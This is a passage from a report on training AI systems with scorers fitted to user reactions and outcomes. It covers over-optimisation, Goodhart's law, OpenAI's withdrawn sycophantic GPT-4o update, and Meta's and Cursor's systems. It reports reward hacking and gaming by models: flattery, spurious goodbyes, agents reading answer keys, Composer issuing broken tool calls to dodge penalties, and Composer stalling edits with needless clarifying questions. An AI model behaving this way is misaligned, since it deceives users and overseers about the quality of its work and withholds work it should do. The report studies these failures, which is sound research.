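| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages depend on an arbitrary zero point because the helpfulness model uses Bradley–Terry scores. The scores do show that helpfulness fell further as the weight on love increased.

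The chatbot became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. With the higher weight, it also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" One user who typed gibberish got a goodbye every time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, probably because people often leave one when a pleasant conversation ends.

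The goodbyes were the most visible fault, but they can explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% more hearts. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. Removing the goodbyes would leave most of the effect of training in place, including whatever else had made the replies less helpful.

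### Prediction before and after training

The correlation of 0.95 is evidence that the love score predicts reactions across ordinary versions of the chatbot, so a developer can use the score to spot a new version that users will probably like less. But the correlation doesn't show that the score would still predict reactions after a generator had been trained on it. Training reinforces anything that raises the score, including habits that hardly varied among the ten earlier versions.

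The evidence for that second claim comes from only two trained versions. Love reactions rose in both, and the version with the higher score got more of them, so the score still predicted reactions, at least in direction. The goodbyes suggest that the problem was using reactions as a measure of a good conversation. Han and colleagues had measured the link between reactions and retention before this training, but they don't report whether users of the trained versions came back more often.

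For each newly trained generator, the support firm should therefore audit the score against reopened tickets and check whether closed tickets still correlate with renewals and with correct answers. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding a high love score only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a generator couldn't make up for an unhelpful reply with a cheerful goodbye.

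### Daily updates and additional rewards

Tastes in advertising change quickly, so some companies keep retraining their reward models. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Baidu that predicts clicks on search ads. Baidu updates it daily by training the previous day's version on new clicks. On test data, its average prediction was 4% above the actual click rate. Because the scorer changes daily, a higher average score on Tuesday than on Monday doesn't by itself mean the texts are better.

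A model trained only on clicks would reward false claims that attract people. Baidu therefore adds two LLM judges with rubrics. One checks whether the text contains knowledge relevant to the user's search, and the other checks whether the advertiser's page supports every claim. Each gives a pass or fail with a written reason, and the generator can then revise the text. In one example, a judge flagged "free shipping" in an advertisement for electric pianos because the seller's page didn't mention it, and the generator removed the phrase.

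The last round of revision raised the share of texts that passed the check against the advertiser's page from 79.8% to 87.2%, while the predicted click rate fell only from 12.5% to 12.4%. When the judges gave verdicts without reasons, 70.6% of texts passed. The evaluation used the same instructions as the training judge, though with a different model, so it may overstate the improvement. In a live test, the system raised advertising revenue by 0.74% (95% confidence interval: 0.13% to 1.40%). The share of its texts that human reviewers gave the top grade also rose by seven percentage points. The test compared the whole system with its predecessor, so it doesn't show how much daily updating helped.

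Another system at Baidu, RELATE, trains on conversions (purchases and similar actions) as well as clicks. Because conversions are rare, Wang and colleagues train one model to predict both, so that what it learns from clicks also helps it predict conversions. They add rewards for varied wording and for text that is correct, relevant and low-risk. In live use, RELATE raised the conversion rate by 9.19% relative to the older system.

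They also trained versions with only some of these rewards, starting from one that rewarded just length and format. The table shows scores after 150 training steps.

| Rewards used | Predicted conversion rate | Variety | Correctness, relevance and low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| + conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| + variety | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
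| + correctness, relevance and low risk | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but made the texts more repetitive and less reliable. The other rewards fixed these problems but removed most of the predicted gain. Some of that gain may have been real and come from claims that the advertiser shouldn't make, and some may have been prediction error, because the generator had found texts that the conversion model overrated. A live test of the intermediate versions would have helped to separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report one. The full system, which also applies some penalties to individual words, reached a predicted conversion rate of 0.203%.

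### Scorers trained on citations

The value of a research idea may take years to show, whereas clicks arrive in minutes. Several teams have trained scorers on citation counts, the number of later papers that refer to a paper. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs, each matching a paper with a far less cited one from the same field and period. They trained language models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked that paper whichever of the two came first, so a model that always picked the first paper would score zero.

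Training raised the best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without this training, and the 1.1-point difference could be due to chance. On papers published in 2025, after the training period, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. Training also improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers came from the same researcher or covered similar topics, so the model had learned more than which authors and subjects are popular.

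Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this scorer to train a generator of research ideas. A panel of three language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained generator 81.5% of the time. A generator trained with a scorer that had never learned from citations still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the citation data. Nobody has carried out the ideas, so their real impact is unknown.

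In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that these pairs compare papers with different aims, which lets a model rely on a topic's popularity. They used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea from each paper, leaving out the results, and sorted about 50,000 papers into five classes by citations per year. Their reward model chose the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without training, and was at most one class off 90.6% of the time.

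Their own data only partly solve the problem. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the data never include two ideas for the same goal, and the model can still do well by learning which goals attract citations. During the generator's training, however, the model compares several ideas for one goal. The model's 48.0% accuracy doesn't measure how well it makes that comparison, just as a judge's overall correlation doesn't measure how well it chooses between drafts.

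*ReviewGuard* (2026) uses single papers instead of pairs. It trains a model to rate papers from 1 to 10. The reward falls as the rating moves away from a target, which is the paper's later citations divided by five, capped at 10. The model also gets a bonus for giving a high enough rating to a paper that later passes 150 citations, which encourages generous ratings for uncertain papers. This may suit a search for neglected work, but it means the ratings are no longer neutral predictions.

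### When to train a scorer and when to revise a rubric

Training a scorer makes most sense when a firm has many outcomes for comparable outputs and people find it hard to say what makes one better. Advertising meets both conditions. A company can show each of two texts thousands of times, and experienced copywriters may still disagree about which will win. The support firm has 10,000 tickets a month, with one noisy outcome each, and its managers can explain most of what makes a reply good. It would probably gain more from reweighting its rubric and adding missing criteria than from training a scorer. A rubric is also quicker to change. If the refund policy changes on Monday, a manager can edit the rubric that day, but a reward model would keep scoring the old answer highly until enough new outcomes had arrived.

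The main drawback of training a scorer directly on outcomes is that people can't read its criteria. A manager who reads the support judge's rubric can object that warmth counts for too much, but a reward model outputs only a number. To work out what their love score rewarded, Han and colleagues had to read replies and run a program that measures positive tone, and they admit that this misses subtler changes. Chen, Ren and colleagues trained their generator directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, because they considered click data too slow and noisy to train one. With their approach, there is no scorer to examine or test on an anchor set before the generator changes.

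The firm can learn some of what the scorer rewards by changing one feature of the replies at a time. It could add a cheerful goodbye to 200 replies, or remove a necessary warning, and see how the scores change. If the goodbye raises them, the firm has found a fault in the scorer before any generator can exploit it. However, this method only works for features someone thinks to test.

The firm can also keep the reward model out of live grading and use it to improve the rubric. A reader would look at pairs of drafts that the reward model and the rubric rank in opposite orders, suggest a reason for the difference, and test that reason on new tickets. If it holds up, it becomes a new criterion that anyone can read and challenge.

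If the firm does use a reward model to grade live replies, it should keep separate checks for duties such as honesty and block any draft that fails one. Adding a penalty to the score isn't enough, because a reply with a false promise could still get the top score if the reward model scored the rest of it highly enough.

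## Why a scorer fitted to outcomes can drift from its intent

A reward model can pass every test against the outcome log and still lead a generator away from what the firm wants. This can happen in three ways, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | What the firm sees | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | The generator finds replies that the scorer overrates | Scores rise, outcomes stall or get worse | Stopping earlier, refitting the scorer to new outcomes |
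| Target mismatch | The scorer predicts the outcome correctly, but the outcome differs from the intent | Scores and outcomes both improve | Auditing the replies, choosing a better outcome |
| Feedback | Earlier replies have changed the customers, and the next scorer learns from the changed behaviour | Each new scorer fits the latest data well | Comparing with customers who never had the new system |

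### Over-optimisation of a fixed scorer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a generator's quality changes as it trains against an imperfect reward model. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of replies that the gold model had labelled. As they optimised a generator against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

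Two formulas fit the gold score *R* well. In both, *d* is the square root of KL, the generator's distance from its starting point.

Picking the best of *n* drafts: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the scorer's errors catch up. For the best of *n* drafts, KL equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 drafts, and picking the best of four already gives over half of the maximum gain. A firm that only chooses among a few drafts is therefore much less exposed than one that trains a generator on the scores.

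Larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat guessing. Larger generators gained less from optimisation, but they did not over-optimise more.

Gao and colleagues also calculated what refitting the reward model should achieve. If the firm refits it at regular intervals, so that training has *k* stages, the formula becomes

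*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*).

The peak therefore moves *k* times further away. At a fixed distance, though, going from two stages to four adds only as much as going from one to two. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same after each refit, which was not tested. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

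The same rise and fall appears in newer experiments where an LLM judge applies a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

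The stronger judge could be biased too, but a constant bias would shift its whole curve rather than bend it downwards. Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no single trick raised the reward every time. In the science runs, this cut the fall from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18, which slowed the over-optimisation but did not stop it.

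In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met at regular checkpoints. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The better judge gave the generator fewer errors to exploit, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

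Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a cheaper warning signal. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the generator learns the rubric's criteria through training. When the weak judge was used for training, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the three models' scores peaked, although the weak judge's score was still rising.

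Over-optimisation can start early in training. *Better Call Reward* (October 2026) describes a model trained on legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, its reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, was still below 0.01 then, so a limit on it might not have caught the problem. By the end of training, the model's answers contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test set had dropped by 43 percentage points.

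True quality can rise and then fall, a pattern that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among drafts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the pattern depends on conditions, and that true quality can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The dangerous errors are those that favour the kinds of reply the generator can learn to produce, since an error that is the same for every reply doesn't affect selection.

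### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants in 2018, according to why a measure and a goal come apart.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals quality plus independent random error, the highest-scored replies are partly good and partly lucky. When both are normally distributed, a reply that scores *s* points above average is better than average by

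*s* × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores two points above average is really one point better. The firm gets a smaller improvement than the score indicates, but a higher score still means a better reply on average. As Gao and colleagues note, this variant alone can't make quality fall.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation produces outputs unlike those on which the measure worked. Among ordinary replies, longer ones may be better because they leave less out. A generator that learns this may write replies five times as long as any in the log, and at that length longer replies are no longer better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two variants to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal one as harder to anticipate.

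The harm depends on how large the measure's rare errors can be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does damage. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Suppose a judge hugely overrates one reply in 1,000 because of some odd phrase. If the judge picks the best of four drafts, the set will include such a reply about 0.4% of the time. With 5,000 drafts, the chance rises to 99%.

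*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a measure and a goal are correlated but changing the measure doesn't affect the goal. For example, informative replies may be both longer and more helpful, but adding words to an uninformative reply doesn't make it more helpful. The surrogate paradox can arise in the same way.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when whoever is being measured manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models. In Wahi's systems, agents reached a 100% pass rate by reading answer keys left in their environment, but their true success rate was 68%.

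### An accurate scorer of the wrong outcome

Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's labels as the truth in their experiments. They acknowledge that this leaves out another source of error, the difference between the labels and what people want. A scorer fitted to outcomes has this problem even if it predicts them perfectly.

Suppose the support firm's replies vary in two ways. One is correctness, *c*. The other is discouragement, *d*, meaning how strongly a reply puts the customer off asking again, for example by warning that further requests may take weeks. Among ordinary replies the two are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Discouragement is bad for customers, but discouraged customers don't reopen tickets. So the intended value and the outcome (here a continuous index of how likely the ticket is to stay closed) are

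*V* = *c* − 0.5*d* and *Y* = *c* + 0.3*d*.

Their correlation is (1 − 0.15)/√(1.25 × 1.09), or about 0.73. Few firms would reject an outcome that tracked the intent so closely.

The firm then trains a generator. Training can change the generator's output only by a limited amount, and discouraging phrases are easier to add than correct answers, so the limit is *c*² + *d*²/9 = 1. The generator could raise correctness by 1, or discouragement by 3, or some of each. Under a scorer fitted to *Y*, it chooses the mix that maximizes *Y*. Let *u* = *d*/3, so that the limit becomes *c*² + *u*² = 1 and the outcome becomes *Y* = *c* + 0.9*u*. The maximum of *Y* is √(1 + 0.81) ≈ 1.35, at *c* = 0.74 and *u* = 0.67, so *d* = 2.01.

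| What the scorer rewards | *c* | *d* | *Y* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *c* + 0.1*d* (a cautious refit) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.22 | 0.53 |
| *c* + 0.3*d* (a full refit to outcomes) | 0.74 | 2.01 | 1.35 | −0.26 |
| *c* − 0.5*d* (the intent itself) | 0.55 | −2.50 | −0.19 | 1.80 |

The refit raises the outcome by about a third but leaves customers worse off than before any training. An analyst using past data would have expected them to be better off, with a *V* of about 1.05, because *V* rises by 0.78 for each point of *Y* among ordinary replies.

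The usual precautions against over-optimisation don't solve this. Fitting the scorer to more tickets would only make its estimate of *Y* more precise. Stopping early doesn't help either, because with a smaller limit the generator divides its effort in the same proportions, and *V* falls from the start. Pulling the weights towards the old rubric, as in the second row, still loses almost half the value. If the firm did find the best generator, whose replies invite customers to come back, customers would reopen more tickets and the firm would probably withdraw the generator.

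The correlation of 0.73 did not show the problem because it measures how ordinary replies vary, while training depends on what is easy to change. If discouragement were as hard to increase as correctness (*c*² + *d*² = 1), the correlation would still be 0.73, but the refit would lower *V* only from 1 to 0.81.

### What economists found about pay

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached similar conclusions about employees in 1991. When a job has several tasks that compete for a worker's attention, and some are hard to measure, paying for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may put less effort into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that weak incentives or a fixed wage can be best in such jobs, even when the measured task is easy to reward. The equivalent for the support firm is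 to train the generator less hard on *Y*.

A fixed wage works because many employees do some unmeasured work anyway, out of habit or pride. The comparison to a generator is limited because nothing similar preserves a quality that its training doesn't reward, although some good behavior from earlier training may remain.

George Baker showed in 1992 why a measure that moves with the employer's goal can still be a poor basis for pay. The worker's actions have to affect the measure in the same way as they affect the goal. In the support example, one unit of effort on correctness raises both *Y* and *V* by 1, while one unit on discouragement raises *Y* by 0.9 and lowers *V* by 1.5. In a linear version of Baker's model, alignment is the cosine of the angle between these two sets of effects:

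(1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1.5) / (√(1 + 0.9²) × √(1 + 1.5²)) ≈ −0.14.

The alignment is slightly negative even though the correlation is 0.73. A firm can estimate the correlation from its log, but it needs experiments with the generator to find out what training would change.

### Correct grades and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues measured something close to target mismatch, with a rubric in place of an outcome. They had the three frontier models compare the medical model trained with the better judge to its untrained version. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged the answers without a rubric.

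On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain and only 9% on errors or other things it should avoid. Listing facts that should appear is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. The evidence is correlational, and no patient or doctor used the answers, so the study doesn't show what real outcomes would have been.

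### A proof that accepted updates can make a system worse

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) proves that a system can get steadily worse even if every update passes a flawless test. The test counts the tasks the system solves within a time limit set for each task, and an update goes through only if it raises that count. The true score also includes tasks solved after the limit.

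In their construction, each new version solves one more task quickly, but gives up on another task that the previous version solved slowly. With six tasks, the sequence looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved late | Failed | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

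In general, with 2*k* tasks, the time-limited score rises from 0 to *k* and the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. The proof involves no deception by the systems and no measurement errors in the test. Something similar could happen at a support firm that measures results after 14 days. Its generator could stop recommending repairs that work but take three weeks, and instead recommend quick fixes that work for fewer customers, because only the quick fixes show results within the 14 days.

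The scorer in this proof never changes, so the result applies to repeated updates to the generator, not to refitting the scorer. It also shows only that such a sequence can exist, not how often one occurs in practice. Moser and colleagues note that a longer time limit would reveal the loss, and recommend using one occasionally. They leave open how fast a system could decline if it learned when the longer tests took place.

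They also prove that if systems can run the test on themselves, no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. This is because a program can be written to do well if the test rejects it and badly if the test accepts it. A fixed time limit blocks that trick, but it doesn't prevent the decline in the table.

### When replies change the next round of data

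The example so far has held customers' behaviour fixed, but in practice the firm's replies affect that behaviour, and the next scorer learns from it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

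"Performative Prediction" calls a model *performatively stable* if refitting it to the data its own use produces gives the same model again. One of the paper's examples can be adapted to the support firm. Suppose 70% of tickets stay closed after detailed replies and 30% after brief ones. The firm then starts showing customers its prediction of whether a reply will solve their problem, which sways some of them. If the scorer predicts closing rates of 0.5 + θ for detailed replies and 0.5 − θ for brief ones, the actual rates are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

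The first scorer predicts 70% for detailed replies, so θ is 0.20. Once customers see the predictions, the actual rate is 74%. The firm refits the scorer to predict 74%, and the actual rate becomes 74.8%. After a few more refits, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 75%. The scorer is perfectly calibrated and further refitting changes nothing, but five of those 75 percentage points come from showing customers the predictions, not from more helpful replies.

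Each refit in this example changes the prediction by a fifth as much as the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges in this way if changes to the model don't shift the data too much and the loss is suitably curved. Otherwise it may never settle. Suppose the firm sends a certain kind of reply unchecked when the scorer rates it highly, and has a human agent correct it when the scorer rates it poorly. The unchecked replies fail, so the next scorer rates that kind of reply poorly. Agents then correct these replies and they succeed, so the scorer after that rates them highly again.

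A stable scorer may not have the smallest prediction error. In the example, a scorer that predicted 83% for detailed replies would be wrong about the rate (77%) but would have a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because it makes customers' behaviour more predictable. The stable scorer and the one with the smallest error are close together under the conditions that Perdomo and colleagues set out, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that they can be far apart in general. Neither stability nor a small error is the support firm's real goal, because a scorer that always predicted success would make no errors if every reply discouraged customers from ever reopening a ticket.

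The theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data, which rules out lasting changes such as customers leaving. Suppose half of 1,000 customers are persistent and reopen 40% of their tickets, while the other half reopen 10%, so 75% of all tickets stay closed. If a new generator annoys 200 of the persistent customers so much that they cancel, the share of tickets that stay closed rises to about 79% among the remaining 800. Going back to the old generator won't bring the lost customers back, and a scorer refitted to the remaining customers' tickets may attribute the gain to whatever is distinctive about the new replies.

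### The case for trusting outcomes

A fixed rubric can also go wrong, because it records what its designer believed when writing it. If the designer was wrong about what helps customers, a firm that refuses to learn from outcomes keeps the mistake and trains every new generator on it. The medical rubrics that favoured long, complete answers, for example, had never been fitted to outcomes. Quinn and colleagues argue that a rubric based on true task results resists drifting towards fluent answers, whereas a judge without that basis can come to reward fluency without anyone noticing.

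The worked example supports this view if one sign changes. Suppose *d* stands for clarity instead of discouragement, so that *V* = *c* + 0.5*d*, and everything else stays the same. The designer's rubric still rewards only correctness and gives a *V* of 1. The scorer refitted to outcomes gives 1.75, close to the maximum of 1.80. If the firm had rejected the outcome data, it would have missed almost half of the value it could have had.

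The log contains the same scores and outcomes in both cases, so the firm needs direct evidence about *V*. A small audit can provide it. If auditors grade 100 ordinary replies for their value to the customer, with a random error of about one point each, the firm can estimate the effect of *d* on *V* to within about 0.2 either way, which is enough to tell +0.5 from −0.5. But the firm can make this estimate only if someone has thought to measure *d*.

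The case for fitting a scorer to outcomes is strongest for questions customers can judge themselves, such as whether a two-line reply solved the problem, and weakest for questions that need an auditor, such as whether the reply was true.

Drift also depends on whether the generator has an easy way to raise the outcome without serving the intent. If the firm treats discouragement as a breach of duty and blocks any reply that is more discouraging than average, the refitted scorer in the first version of the example gives a *V* of 1, the same as the original rubric. Outcomes can then guide the choice among the remaining replies with much less risk.

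A later outcome may remove the conflict. Suppose discouraged customers are somewhat less likely to renew, so that renewals follow *c* − 0.2*d*. This formula understates the harm by more than half, but a generator trained on renewals would still learn to avoid discouraging customers, and would reach a *V* of 1.63. The outcome doesn't need the right weight on a quality that is easy to change, as long as the sign is right. But renewals are much noisier than reopened tickets, so the firm would need many more customers to establish that the sign is negative.

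## What happened when systems learned from users and markets

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The company later described how it had trained, tested and approved the update, including the reward signals it used. Meta and Cursor have also published accounts of their own systems. Other researchers have trained models on simulated users, which lets them study more harmful behaviour without exposing real people to it.

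### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company also says that user feedback probably amplified the shift and that memory made flattery worse in some cases.

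Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.8. If one change gives predicted thumbs-ups a weight of 0.3, the honest reply still wins, by 1.06 to 0.94. A second change that adds another 0.3 would give the same result if tested alone, so a team that tested the changes separately would approve both. Together they raise the weight to 0.6, and the flattering reply wins by 1.18 to 1.12.

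Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI relied on the positive results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it now describes as wrong.

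*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said users in the A/B test preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

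In this case, thumbs-ups and return visits both favoured the flattering version, even though return visits are usually the better measure and Bing adopted a similar one after its bug. People may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because it praises them, and a short test can't separate these reasons. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is only an association, since people who are already struggling may use the chatbot more.

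Averages also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 people in each group, that would be about 70 people per group. If the new version drove all 70 away, the share of users who return would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points, far too little to detect.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Many users complained about the flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The restored version was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI had released that version in late March and didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

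### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its longer account, it promised to change how it approves launches. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could then block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Hands-on testing would count for more, and some updates would go to volunteers first. OpenAI also promised better offline and A/B tests, closer checks against its published rules for model behaviour, and public notes on the known limitations of each update.

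The evidence of follow-through is clearest for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the standard model's replies were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

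OpenAI had therefore added a missing criterion to its scorer. The company doesn't say whether the grader in these tests was independent of the one it used in training, so the model may partly have learned what that grader rewards. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, calls the change a large improvement but raises the concern that training against obvious flattery will eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. The A/B figures are more reassuring than the fixed test because they come from real conversations, but a grader that misses subtle flattery would miss it in those conversations too.

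OpenAI later widened its tests. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80%. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

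OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### A reward model that stopped predicting engagement

Meta's developers gave users' reactions a smaller role in a system that writes as fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the system, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. The main reward model learned from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies. Other models predicted whether users would, for example, continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found these user signals noisy even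 after heavy filtering, and eventually used two of them, only to select training examples.

Meta tested each new version on users for a week. Seven of the eight increased both the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the system) and its depth (how much they used it, among those who used it at all). The exception was version 12, which raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. Yet the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, a higher share than for any of the successful versions.

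Before the A/B test, the reward model had preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time on prompts from Meta's internal testers, which could have served as a warning. Nie and colleagues concluded that the new version had over-fitted to the kind of user conversations they had used to train the reward model. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aim for a win rate of about 60% and never above 65%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit and engagement rose again, though eight releases are too few to establish where the limit should be.

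The A/B test revealed this over-optimisation. But because Meta's stated goal was engagement, a version that kept people talking in ways that were bad for them would have counted as a success, as HH did at OpenAI.

### Training on programmers' reactions at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, and trains the model on the way programmers respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The editor records what users do after each of Composer's replies, and Cursor converts this activity into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version on its own test suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version that Cursor is about to update. With older data, the model would be more likely to over-optimise.

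In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, its code stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies were 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or say whether the first two measures were part of the reward. If they were, the test shows that training improved the measures it targeted. Programmers may keep mediocre edits because fixing them would take too long, so showing that the code was better would require other evidence, such as later bug fixes.

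Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways in which Composer learned to avoid penalties. The first involved tool calls, the commands with which the model reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples were never penalized.

Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds on a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing. Each failed attempt makes further attempts less likely, so broken calls become more common even without a reward. This resembles the selective-labels problem, except that here the generator influenced which of its own outcomes were missing. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures.

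In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, which made the fault harder to define, but the reward never shifted back towards editing, however often Composer asked. The share of replies containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

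Both repairs changed the scorer. Training longer on the old reward would have strengthened both habits. Jackson and colleagues say they found the second fault through monitoring, but don't explain how they found the first.

### Do real users make gaming harder?

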